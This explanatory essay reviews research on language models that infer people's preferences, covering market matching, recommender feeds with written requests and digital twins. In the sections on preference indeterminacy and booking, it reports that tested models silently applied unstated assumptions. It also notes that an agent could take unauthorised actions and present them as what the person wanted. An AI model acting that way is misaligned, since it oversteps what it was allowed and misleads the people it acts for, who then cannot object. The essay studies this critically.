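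Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, tested whether a language model can produce a full ranking from a short description. In their example, someone likes crisp, tart fruit and avoids fruit with pits, so they rank an apple above a banana and a banana above a cherry. If a date is added, the person doesn't have to rank everything again. A date has a pit and isn't tart, so it goes below the cherry. GPT-4o put all four fruits in that order.

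### Putting a number on each option

The researchers recruited 781 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies. Each person wrote advice for a friend choosing tasks on their behalf, including what to look for and what to avoid. They then ranked 50 realistic tasks, each of which took 5 to 45 minutes and paid $10 to $20 an hour. People could earn a bonus if their advice fitted their ranking.

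One participant preferred many short studies to a few long ones and disliked anything over ten minutes. They enjoyed giving feedback to businesses but didn't want to do many political studies or share much personal information.

The researchers turned such a description into numbers using a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The person's favourite task gets a utility of 1 and their least favourite gets 0. To score any other task, the model compares doing it for certain with a gamble that gives the favourite with probability $p$ and the least favourite otherwise. The task's utility is the value of $p$ at which the person would like the task and the gamble equally.

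Suppose this participant's favourite is a five-minute game that pays $1, and their least favourite is a 20-minute survey on political attitudes that pays $4. The model now has to place a product test that takes 15 minutes and pays $3.50. The test offers a chance to give feedback to a business, but it breaks the ten-minute limit. At $p = 0.9$ the gamble will almost certainly give the game, so the person should gamble. At $p = 0.2$ it will probably give the political survey, so they should take the product test. If the model puts the balance at 0.6, then:

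$$u(\text{product test}) = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$$

The description and the tasks come from the study, but the favourite, the least favourite and the 0.6 are invented. In practice, the prompt explains the gamble and asks for a list of probabilities, so the model doesn't work through trial values of $p$. Each list covers a small batch of tasks, because the model sometimes returned the wrong number of answers for longer lists.

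These numbers contain information that a ranking lacks. Two people might both put the game first and the product test second, but one gives the product test 0.95 and the other 0.3. If only one of them can have the game, it should probably go to the second person, since the first likes the product test almost as much. The numbers can't show who cares more overall, though, because everyone's scale runs from 0 to 1, whether they love their favourite task or find all 50 mildly boring.

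The full ranking relied on more than the paragraph. Rusak and colleagues took each person's favourite from the top of that person's own ranking, and the model used the paragraph to pick the least favourite and place everything in between. A system with only the paragraph would have to guess the favourite too.

### What the model adds

The 50 tasks included a memory test and a study in which people rate jokes. Both take 15 minutes and pay $3.50, and nothing in the participant's paragraph indicates which they would prefer. The model still has to score both. It can give them the same score, or rely on what people generally enjoy and score the joke study higher.

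Relying on general tastes is often sensible. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to read pairs of life stories and choose the life they would prefer. The stories varied in things like income, longevity and working conditions. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

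A model that leaned towards the most common answer would produce this result. If 70% of people prefer the first life, a model that always picks it agrees with 70% of them, while two people chosen at random agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). But the model would be wrong about everyone in the other 30%, so people with unusual tastes have the most to lose from leaving something out of their description.

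It is less clear how much even a carefully written description can convey. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulated market in which customers looked for contractors. Matches were better when a language model interpreted customers' free text than when customers filled out a standard form. Most of the gain came from extracting more information from messy text, and follow-up questions added little, at least with the prompts used. However, each simulated customer's preferences were just six weights, which a paragraph can cover.

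The same essay also reports a contrary theoretical result by Annie Liang. If personality has enough dimensions, meeting two people in person beats searching through infinitely many AI representations of people, because the errors in the representations grow faster than the benefit of having more of them. A paragraph may be far too little for choosing a spouse, even if it is enough for choosing a plumber.

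### Checking against unfinished rankings

The obvious way to check the model's numbers is to compare them with the rankings people made themselves. Unfortunately, most people hadn't finished ranking. The 50 tasks started in a random order, and Rusak and colleagues worked out the smallest number of moves that would turn each person's starting list into their final one. If a list starts as A, B, C, D, E and ends as D, A, B, C, E, the answer is one, since moving D is enough. For a list of $n$ tasks:

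$$\text{minimal moves} = n - L$$

Here $L$ is the size of the largest group of tasks, adjacent or not, that are still in their starting order relative to each other.

Fully sorting 50 shuffled tasks takes about 39 moves on average and hardly ever fewer than 34. The participants' final lists were about 19 moves from their starting order, and roughly 90% of participants were below 34. So on average, about 31 tasks were still in the same order relative to each other as in the computer's initial shuffle, compared with about 11 expected by chance in a fully sorted list.

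Most people pulled their favourites to the top one after another, and some also pushed a few tasks to the bottom, but they hardly touched the middle. Teams of MBA students had more at stake, since they were ranking 31 companies to decide which one they would spend a semester working with. They had days to do it and sorted more thoroughly than the online participants, but they still left their lists unfinished.

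Rusak and colleagues take this to mean that people hadn't revealed their full preferences. Some may have had nothing more to reveal, because they didn't care whether a memory test came 27th or 33rd. Either way, much of the order in the middle came from the shuffle, and reproducing that part wouldn't show that a model can predict preferences.

The researchers compared the two rankings by counting the pairs of tasks that appeared in opposite orders. Excluding the favourite, which was the same in both by design, left 49 tasks, or 1,176 pairs. A random ranking would disagree on about half of them. The model's rankings were clearly closer to people's than random rankings were, but far from identical. Disagreement tended to be smaller for people who had made more moves (a correlation of −0.38).

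We would expect this correlation if the model is partly right and the rankings are partly random. But people who sort carefully probably also write more careful descriptions, so the correlation could also arise because the model did worse for people who wrote their paragraph hastily.

### Letting people choose between the results

Choosing between three tasks is much easier than ranking 50, so the researchers invited everyone back two days later to do that, and 704 people returned. Each of the three tasks came from a simulated market of 50 people in which only one person could have each task. The markets used different methods to share the tasks out:

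- **Single application.** In the first session, everyone had applied for one task, knowing that a lottery would decide if several people wanted it and that the losers would get nothing. Only 23% applied for their own favourite, so many people seem to have expected competition.
- **Taking turns.** People go in a random order, and each gets the highest task on their own ranking that is still available.
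- **Pseudo-market.** Everyone gets the same amount of pretend money to spend on chances of getting particular tasks, and popular tasks cost more. This method used the model's utilities. Someone who would be nearly as happy with their second choice can buy a better chance of that instead.

Some people saw tasks from a crowded market, where the other 49 participants had the rankings most similar to their own. The rest saw tasks from an uncrowded market, where the other 49 had the rankings most different from their own. Nobody knew which method had produced which task.

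In uncrowded markets, about 45% chose the task from their single application, about 35% chose the one from taking turns, and only about 20% chose the one from the pseudo-market, which used the model's utilities. In crowded markets, the single application's share fell to around 30% and the pseudo-market's rose substantially. Taking turns was the most popular there, so the pseudo-market's share can have been at most about 35%.

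The results don't support the claim in Rusak and colleagues' abstract that people prefer the model's matches to simpler alternatives when crowding is high. A simpler alternative won, using the unfinished human rankings. It probably did well because people had sorted the part of their rankings that mattered. When the researchers simulated taking turns, over 90% of matches came from people's top 15 tasks.

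The experiment also changed the assignment method and the source of the preferences at the same time. The pseudo-market used the model's numbers, while the other two methods used people's own choices. A person who preferred the pseudo-market's task might have done so because of how the method assigns tasks, or because the model estimated their preferences accurately. Running the same method on both kinds of preferences would separate the two explanations.

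The researchers' simulations of whole markets look better for the model. When many people wanted the same tasks, the pseudo-market produced higher utilities than the other methods. But the pseudo-market had used those same utilities to assign the tasks, so the test was partly circular. Rusak and colleagues raise this objection, but reply that the model agreed strongly with people about their top tasks and that the follow-up provides a direct check.

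The first reply is weak because the researchers had told the model each person's favourite. A better reply is that, in their simulations of crowded markets, the pseudo-market still got more people close to their top choices, judged by people's own rankings, which didn't come from the model. But when people saw the actual tasks, they more often chose the ones assigned by taking turns.

A fairer test of the model would use options that people hadn't ranked properly. In the follow-up, 67% of people in crowded markets and 83% in uncrowded ones had at least one task from their own top ten available. A newer study may come closer to that test. *Benjamin Manning Resume* lists "Taste-as-Program", by the same three researchers, as work in progress. Strange Loop Canon describes what is probably the same project, in which people wrote about the job they wanted and ranked between 10 and 100 options.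 People stopped putting in more effort as the lists got longer, and their choices became less stable. The written descriptions worked much better for long lists, since a model can score one more job with almost no extra compute.

Easier matching could create crowding of its own. In Strange Loop Canon's simulated market, giving every customer an AI agent sent contractors five times as many requests. The share that got a response fell from 48% to 2%, and the overall benefit fell by 88%. Introducing prices recovered most of the loss. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) also expect agents to cause congestion, even though agents make it easier to find out what people want.

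### Questions that preferences don't settle

The gamble method requires a number for every task, even when the description gives little information about that task. A careful model would sometimes reply that it can't tell. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested whether models detect when a person's stated preferences aren't enough to answer a question.

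Suppose two people rank five dishes in the same order: pizza, sushi, burgers, jambalaya, tiramisu. We can't tell from this ranking whether either person would prefer a meal of sushi and tiramisu or one of burgers and jambalaya, because sushi ranks above both burgers and jambalaya, but tiramisu ranks below them. The utilities below are invented, and the totals assume that a meal's value is the sum of its dishes' values.

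| | Sushi | Burgers | Jambalaya | Tiramisu | Sushi and tiramisu | Burgers and jambalaya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | **1.1** | 0.7 |
| Second person | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.0 | **1.5** |

Two people can rank dishes the same way but want different meals. A ranking of dishes shows which of two meals a person prefers only if each dish in one meal can be paired with its own dish in the other that ranks no higher. For example, if someone ranks sushi above burgers and jambalaya above tiramisu, they must prefer a meal of sushi and jambalaya to one of burgers and tiramisu.

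Hosseini and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The models were almost always right when one bundle clearly beat the other. When neither bundle was clearly better, GPT-5.2 recognised this in 17% of cases and the other three in 10% or fewer.

In nearly all the other cases, the models chose the bundle whose best item ranked higher. In the example, they would give both people the sushi and tiramisu. They stuck to this rule even when one bundle contained a single item and the other contained 20. The rule isn't absurd, and stating it would give the person a chance to object. But the models described it as an assumption in at most 17% of their answers, and applied it without mentioning it in 70% to 100%.

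The researchers also rewrote the questions as a story about a person choosing a meal, in case the original lists of codes had confused the models. GPT-5.2 recognised none of the 60 unsettled comparisons, and gpt-oss-120b recognised 2%.

The two models more often reported that an item was missing, doing so in a third to a half of cases where a question concerned something the person had never ranked. Producing a whole ranking was harder. Hosseini and colleagues asked for a ranking of four items, "if known", when two of them were missing from the person's list. The correct response was to rank only the two listed items. Gemini did so at most 20% of the time, and the other three models never did. In some simpler questions, Gemini added the missing items to the end of the list in alphabetical order.

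### Offering "not enough information"

An obvious fix is to give the model an explicit option to decline. The effect is easiest to see in a test that used separate statements, such as "prefers A to B" and "prefers B to C", instead of a full ranking. Those two statements imply that the person prefers A to C. If no chain of statements connects two items, there is no way to tell which one the person prefers.

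The table shows how often each model answered correctly when given 150 statements about 100 items. In the settled questions, the model had to find a long chain. "Open" means the model could answer freely, and "with option" means it chose from a list that included "not enough information".

| Model | Unsettled, open | Unsettled, with option | Settled, open | Settled, with option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
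| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

The option was a complete success on unsettled questions, but it also led Claude to declare most of the settled questions open, although Claude had answered every one of them correctly without it. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b made this mistake with or without the option. They stopped searching before they found the chain, which also explains why they did so well when there was no chain to find. Only Gemini did well on both kinds of question.

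Other fixes helped only partly. When the models could write and run code, they stopped making mistakes on settled questions about long lists, but they got every unsettled bundle question wrong because they built the same assumption into their programs. Telling the models not to assume anything didn't work reliably either. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need to test them on both kinds of question to find out.

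### Buying and booking for someone

An agent that books a trip faces the same problem as the model choosing a meal. Suppose a traveller ranks a direct flight first, then a quiet hotel, then a flight with one stop, and last a hotel beside a motorway. One package has the direct flight and the motorway hotel, and the other has the one-stop flight and the quiet hotel. The ranking doesn't settle which package is better. An agent that compares the best items first will book the one with the direct flight, even though the traveller may mind a week of traffic noise more than a stop.

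Hosseini and colleagues warn that such an agent may take actions the person never authorised and present them as what the person wanted. The traveller may not notice the mistake, since the agent can truthfully say that a direct flight was at the top of their list.

Utilities would settle the choice, but only if they come from the traveller. If the model makes up the strength of each preference, the choice still rests on an assumption. The prompt that Rusak and colleagues used has the model return only the probabilities, so a reader can't tell from the output whether a 0.6 rests on a clear statement or a guess.

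One improvement would be to ask the model for a range for each package. It might put the direct-flight package between 0.4 and 0.9 and the quiet-hotel package between 0.5 and 0.8. Since the ranges overlap, the agent would ask whether the traveller would accept a stop to get a quieter room, much as the feed interviews fill gaps. This would work only if the width of the ranges matched the model's uncertainty, and its record on unsettled questions gives little reason to assume that it would.

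When the preferences already form a list, an ordinary program can check whether they settle the choice, so the model doesn't need to judge that. It also makes sense to leave the allocation of scarce options to a standard algorithm, as Rusak and colleagues did, because the models Hosseini and colleagues tested became much worse at working out such allocations themselves as the number of people grew.

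An agent that asks about every gap would hand most of the work back to the person. How often it should ask depends largely on how serious a mistake would be. It can guess between two similar lunches and mention the assumption afterwards, but it should ask before booking a flight the traveller can't cancel.

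## Combining what people ask for with what they do

Most working systems use behaviour to fill in what a person's request leaves out. The request may cover only one of the dozens of subjects the person cares about, and a feed has to pick the next post immediately, whereas an agent that books flights can stop and ask a question. The news reader who asked for long science articles never mentioned football or local politics, but their clicks give some idea of whether to show them either.

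Another reason is that LLMs are far too slow to score a whole catalogue, which on a large platform may contain billions of posts. They can score a short list, but if that list was chosen based on clicks and contains no long science articles, reordering it can't add one.

Platforms also have their own aims, since they make money from attention. They usually decide how much each signal counts by running experiments on their users. *CTRL-Rec* notes that people rarely use existing controls, such as "see less often" buttons, and that these controls often don't work. Platforms therefore know much more about what people click on than about what they want.

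Behaviour alone can produce a feed that people like. For You's *Most Liked Custom Feed on Bluesky* describes a feed that finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows what else they have liked recently. More than 50,000 people have liked the feed. But likes don't always show what people want to see. Wiggins (2026), in *A Bluesky feed for one*, describes building a personal feed from past likes and finding that many of them were social gestures. Someone who likes a friend's holiday photo may not want more holiday photos.

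### Making the model's judgement cheap

*CTRL-Rec* adds a written request to an ordinary recommender. A language model judges in advance how well many items meet many requests, and a much cheaper model learns to imitate its judgements, which is called distillation. The researchers used films, and the training data took three steps to produce:

1. Claude 3.5 wrote a summary of each film, including its plot, tone, likely audience and any content people might want to avoid.
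2. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked at people's past ratings in MovieLens, a public dataset, and made up requests they might type. These ranged from "need something short" to 1990s horror without zombies.
3. Llama 3.1 70B judged how well randomly chosen films met each request, from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged over the probabilities it gave to the five numbers, so 60% on 4 and 40% on 5 became a score of 4.4.

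They then trained two embedding models on 220,000 of these judgements. One turns the person's request into a vector and the other does the same for a film, and the dot product of the two vectors approximates Llama's score:

$$v(u,i,r) \approx f(u,r)^{T} g(i)$$

Here $v$ is how satisfied user $u$ would be with item $i$ after making request $r$. The service prepares the film vectors $g(i)$ in advance, as with ordinary embeddings, and computes only $f(u,r)$ for a new request. For ten million items and 1,000 simultaneous requests, the researchers estimate that this is at least 100 million times more efficient than asking the language model about each item, which makes it practical to search the whole catalogue.

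The method ranks films by how close they are to the request, even when few films meet it. For "Movies with a green ogre", it returned two *Shrek* films, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*. It did well with a request for films that feel like *Her* but aren't about AI, suggesting *Lars and the Real Girl* and *Beginners*, among others. This is encouraging because ordinary embeddings handle "not" badly, but it is only one example.

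### How the weight changes the ranking

The request becomes one more term in the weighted sum that a conventional recommender already uses:

$$\text{score}(u,i,r) = \sum_k w_k f_k(u,i) + w_{\text{control}}\, v(u,i,r)$$

The first part contains the usual predictions, such as the chance that the person will like or share the item. The weight $w_{\text{control}}$ sets how much the request counts.

Suppose the news reader has asked for long science articles and no true crime, but often opens murder stories late at night. The numbers below are invented. "Engagement" is the whole first part of the formula, and "fit" is $v$.

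| Article | Engagement | Fit | Weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast recap about a disappearance | 0.8 | 0.1 | **0.80** | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Geneticists who identify murderers | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.70 | **0.95** | **1.20** | 1.70 |
| Feature on eels | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 1.10 | **2.00** |

With no weight on the request, the podcast recap ranks first and the eels last. At a weight of 2, the order reverses. At weights in between, the genetics article ranks first because it does fairly well on both measures, even though it is partly about murder. A weighted sum favors compromises, which suits a request like "more science" but not one like "nothing about true crime".

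The researchers mention other ways to combine the two parts, such as removing every item whose fit is below a threshold. A threshold of 0.6 would leave only the eels. It would also remove the football and local politics, which the reader likes but didn't ask for. A system would do better to check the ban separately and use the weighted sum for everything else.

In their own experiments, the researchers ranked all the films twice, once by engagement and once by how well they fit the request, and combined each film's two positions. This worked better than combining the scores, probably because the two sets of scores were spread out very differently. They set the weight on the request to 0.995. If engagement gets the remaining 0.005, one place in the request ranking counts as much as 199 places in the engagement ranking.

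Engagement can still decide the order among films that all roughly meet the request, despite its weight of only 0.005, because there were about 87,000 films and their engagement ranks could differ by thousands. A film ranked 20th for the request and 20,000th for engagement would score 0.995 × 20 + 0.005 × 20,000 = 119.9. Lower scores rank higher, so it would place below a film ranked 50th for the request and 1,000th for engagement, which would score 54.75.

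### What the tests found

The first test of *CTRL-Rec* was a simulation. The researchers picked two MovieLens users at random and measured how close the first user's top ten films could get to the second user's. One method used only genre and decade filters, which the researchers chose by looking at the second user's list. The other combined filters with requests written by Gemini, which could also see that list and had up to three attempts from each starting set of filters.

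Filters closed much of the gap between the lists. Adding requests removed about 45% of the remaining distance for the pairs furthest apart and about 30% for the closest pairs. This shows that written requests can reach lists that filters can't. But few real people know exactly which ten films they are aiming for, and the simulation kept only Gemini's best attempt.

The researchers then tested the system on 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each person spent eight minutes using filters alone and eight minutes using filters and written requests, in varying order. Both versions started from recommendations based on the person's own ratings. The first four rows below show average answers on a seven-point scale.

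| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to control | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Able to express preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfied with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Films marked "interested" | 14% | 16% |
| Films already watched | 15% | 5% |

The differences in effort and in films marked "interested" were not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that requests gave people more control without reducing engagement. But with only 19 people and a few minutes of use, the study could easily have missed a moderate drop in engagement. Clicks on "interested" are also very different from watching time, which a platform would care about.

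The study supports adding requests to a behaviour-based recommender. It doesn't show what behaviour adds to a request, because the researchers didn't test a version that used the request alone. The interviews give some reason to think that behaviour helps. One participant began with a detailed request, then decided to leave details out: "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want". Another asked for older films they would like, which means little without a history of their behaviour. But the same participant also asked for films to watch with a partner, and one person's ratings are a poor guide to what two people will enjoy together.

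### Controls that people can already use

Several large services now accept requests in ordinary language. On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, people can ask to see more or less of something by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo". According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), the request changes their feed for three days, and others can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. The feature launched in February in the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand. A private version, Your Algo, followed in June.

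The request is added to a system that already makes many predictions about what a person will do. Meta's *Instagram Threads Feed AI system* (2025) lists predictions of how likely a person is to like, reply to, click on or scroll past a post, and of how long they will spend viewing it. Some of these predictions use recent behaviour, such as which posts the person liked in the last 15 minutes.

Instagram's Your Algorithm feature lets people enter topics they want to see more or less of. Facebook introduced its version in October 2026 for both the main feed and Reels, its short videos. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that people can add or remove topics from the system's list of their interests, or type what they like into a chatbot prompt. When someone marks a post "interested" or "not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked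 about it.

Changes on Facebook take effect immediately, but how long they last as later clicks accumulate is less clear. *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a guide by the marketing company Postoria, explains that language models interpret the feedback alongside viewing and engagement, and that Meta has published no formula for weighing them. Nobody outside Meta can therefore tell whether Facebook's equivalent of $w_{\text{control}}$ is large or small.

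Meta's other controls are more definite. Its *User Control* lists a 30-day "snooze" for suggested posts and a hidden-words list. A vegetarian could use the word list to hide suggested posts with "steak" in the caption or hashtags. The list would miss an uncaptioned photo of a steak, but the person knows what the rule is.

Google has added a prompt-based Custom Feed to YouTube, and its Discover news feed now also takes written requests. *The prompt-driven feed leaves the labs* (1492.vision, 2026) describes how Discover turns a request such as "less anxiety-inducing news" into instructions to show more or less of something. That request is about tone, so storing it as a list of topics could lose its meaning.

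Bluesky's Attie, a separate app that was in beta testing in spring 2026, lets people describe the feed they want. A person might ask for "electronic music and experimental sound from people in my network", and a coding agent builds a feed to match, according to Slashdot's *Bluesky's Newest Product*. The request presumably lasts as long as the person keeps the feed. Attie also draws on what the person likes and has been talking about, according to The Letter Two's *Bluesky Thinks AI Can Fix What Platforms Broke on Social Media* (2026).

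MySky, a Bluesky feed by the researchers Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta, lets people see and change its weights. It had more than 60,000 daily users by the end of August 2026. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) gives example settings that draw 30% of posts from accounts the person follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the person has liked before, and 25% from popular posts. Raising one share lowers the others. Other sliders set how much predicted engagement and "constructiveness" count in the ranking, and a panel shows why each post appeared.

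The constructiveness score rises with reasoning, curiosity and respect, and falls with scapegoating and moral outrage. By default it has the same weight as engagement, so the designers' values shape the feed of anyone who doesn't change the sliders. Stray and DiResta acknowledge this and argue that no algorithm is free of values. Users can lower the score's weight, whereas they can't adjust the values built into Facebook's own ranking.

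AT Protocol's *MySky* does not yet take written requests, but it lists as "coming soon" a language model that scores posts against a person's prompt. The score would be one more signal, much as in *CTRL-Rec*, except that the person would set its weight. *CTRL-Rec* suggests that platforms could offer this control, and a slider between "what I asked for" and "what I usually open" should be simple to add.

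### When behaviour contradicts an instruction

In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026), who studies news recommenders, asks what should happen when someone gives an instruction and then behaves differently. Trattner imagines a person who spends two weeks reading everything about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and the person moves on, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness.

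In a weighted sum, engagement can come to outweigh an instruction even if no one changes the instruction. In the earlier example, a weight of 2 put the eels ahead of the genetics article by 2.00 to 1.70. Suppose the reader then opens a few more murder stories, and the engagement score rises to 0.95 for genetics and falls to 0.1 for the eels. The genetics article now leads by 1.95 to 1.90, and the feed doesn't show the reader that engagement has outweighed the request.

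The argument for following people's instructions over their clicks is that an instruction is deliberate and its meaning is fairly clear. Trattner points out that someone may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them, or because they are checking whether it is true. Some people also write instructions because they don't trust their own clicks, and a feed that follows the clicks anyway fails the people who most need their instructions followed. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) quotes Ravi Iyer, who wants feeds to serve people "what they want to want".

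There is a reasonable case for using behaviour too. People rarely open their settings, so an instruction they wrote during a bad week could shape their feed for years. They may also ask for what they think they ought to read. Someone who asks for only serious news and then skips all of it may stop opening the feed if it doesn't take the skipping into account. A system can also misunderstand an instruction, and skipped posts may be the only sign that it did.

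Trattner says "show less" can adapt to later behaviour if the service explains that it will, but an explicit removal or pause should last for its stated period unless the person deliberately changes it. Reading one related article shouldn't end it early. Trattner also wants people to be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest, and to be told what they will see instead.

This seems right, mainly because the two mistakes do different amounts of harm. Keeping a ban on true crime too long makes the reader miss some articles they could still find by searching, while lifting it too soon shows them what they asked not to see, perhaps for a painful reason. Clicks can still be useful without overriding the reader's request. After the reader clicks on a third murder story, the app could ask whether to keep the ban, and leave it in place until they answer.

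Current products avoid the conflict more than they resolve it. Dear Algo requests last three days, so they seldom become outdated, but someone who never wants to see a subject would have to keep posting the request. TikTok says its topic controls don't remove subjects entirely. Instagram's reset clears recommendations, but the app then learns from behaviour again, so an interest the person meant to remove could return.

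Trattner explains that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the main factors in their recommendations and how people can influence them. Very large platforms must also offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. Neither rule requires platforms to keep following a user's instructions. The European Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on protecting minors do recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects. A simple outside test of whether instructions last could be to exclude a topic, read one article about it, and count how often the topic comes back.

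### Who holds the profile

Facebook holds a person's request, their history and the weights. A profile in plain words could loosen that control, because the person can copy it to another service. A learned vector is useful only with the model that produced it, or one trained to match it. But the person's history wouldn't move with the profile, so the new service would start with only what they thought to write.

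Bluesky gets around this because its underlying system, the AT Protocol, lets outside developers read people's posts and likes. One person can therefore run For You from a gaming PC, and MySky can offer personalised ranking without owning the network. People can switch feeds without starting again. But this access also lets developers they have never heard of study their likes, and whoever runs a feed may learn which posts they viewed. Stray (2026), in *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, promises open data only "within the limits of privacy", which may allow little sharing of data from personal feeds.

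A readable profile reveals more than a vector does to anyone who happens to see it. A partner who picks up the phone would immediately understand "avoid posts about miscarriage" but would learn nothing from a list of decimals. Exclusions can be the most revealing lines, since people often exclude a subject because it is painful. Dear Algo makes this worse by requiring users to post their requests publicly. That is harmless for a request about basketball, but someone who wants fewer posts about an eating disorder would have to disclose that to others.

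Hiding the profile wouldn't make it private, because the company could still infer a pregnancy or an illness from clicks and act on the guess, while the person couldn't see or correct it. Storing less would be better. A service could delete the text of a temporary request after converting it into a vector, or do the conversion on the person's phone. This would reduce the exposure but not remove it, since a vector that finds posts about an illness still reveals something about the illness. A lasting ban has to stay readable so the person can check or change it, which makes it more important who else can open the page.

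## How accurately models predict an individual

A profile, whether built from requests or clicks, is useful only if a model can use it to predict what the person will want. Researchers test this by having the model predict answers or choices they have withheld from it. A score of 70% could be excellent or worthless, depending on how consistent the person is and how well a model could do without knowing anything about them.

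### Why nobody can score 100%

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of how consistent people's preferences are. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of the 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had originally called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

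Even a perfect model of these people would therefore make mistakes, though it could be right more than 68% of the time. If each person picked their usual favourite 80% of the time, they would choose the same answer twice in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²), and a model that always predicted the favourite would be right 80% of the time. People would also agree with themselves 68% of the time if they had firm views on 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, but then no model could be right more than 68% of the time. The highest achievable accuracy for this group is probably between 68% and 80%.

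Some inconsistency comes from questions that people have no real view on. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases where someone rated the same chatbot reply differently on different occasions. In 57% of them, the content gave no reason to hold a stable opinion, as when the chatbot answered "Hello" with a greeting. In another 32%, people could reasonably judge the reply in more than one way. One person rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

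Language models answer surveys more consistently than the people they imitate. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), GPT-5.4 simulated survey respondents with a test-retest reliability of 0.93, compared with 0.78 for real people, where 1 means identical answers every time.

### Digital twins and the average answer

A digital twin is a language model that receives a person's data and answers questions as that person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) describes a well-known early study that built twins of about 1,000 people, partly from two-hour interviews. The twins reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

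As in the test with life stories, though, a model can score well by predicting the typical answer for everyone. Say two readers rate their interest in true crime at 80 and 40 out of 100, and the average is 60. A model that predicts 60 for both is off by 20 each time. A model that predicts 95 and 15 is off by 15 and 25, which is also 20 on average. The two models have the same average error, but only the second could help a news app decide which reader to show a story about a murder trial.

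Ahn and colleagues checked for this in Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 Americans who answered more than 500 questions, some of them twice. The table shows how well three methods predicted the second set of answers.

| Prediction | Accuracy | Compared with the person's own earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own earlier answers | 81.6% | 100% |
| The average of other people's answers | 75.6% | 93% |
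| Digital twin | 72.7% | 89% |

The twin had a long record of the person's other answers and still did worse than a method that ignored the person entirely. The same thing happened in three other datasets. (The average does have an advantage, since it requires other people's answers to the same question. A recommender has those for a popular film but not for one that came out this morning.)

To find out what the twins knew about individuals, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answer to each question from both the person's answer and the prediction, then measured how closely the remainders matched:

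$$R^2 = \text{Corr}\left(z_{pi} - \bar{z}_i,\; \hat{z}_{pi} - \bar{z}_i\right)^2$$

Here $z_{pi}$ is person $p$'s answer to question $i$, $\hat{z}_{pi}$ is the prediction, and $\bar{z}_i$ is the average answer. Because people changed some of their answers over about four weeks, the highest possible score was 61.2%. The twins scored 5.3%, so human inconsistency explains only a small part of their failure.

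Most of what the twins missed was specific to individual questions. For example, a general description of someone's personality won't reveal that they like jazz more than most people do, or coriander less. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific information, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

### Good at groups, poor at individuals

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a larger test with new questions. They invited people from Twin-2K-500 to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article, and asked their digital twins the same questions. Their accuracy measure includes partial credit for near misses, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. They calculated the correlation across people for each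 question, so it rises only if the model can tell people apart.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving a model hundreds of a person's answers about their personality, reasoning and spending improved its accuracy by 0.002 over giving it demographics, a difference that was not statistically significant. The answers did raise the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is low.

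The twins were more useful for predicting whole groups. Their average answer to a question was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying ten real people. That might be accurate enough for a first look at a new survey. But the twins stereotyped people, differed too little from each other, represented some groups better than others, showed ideological bias and were too rational.

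Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found much the same with a range of other models. Accuracy on 17 tasks was between 68% and 72%, but correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance. The twins were also more rational than people. In one vaccine scenario, roughly 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but the twins from five models refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time.

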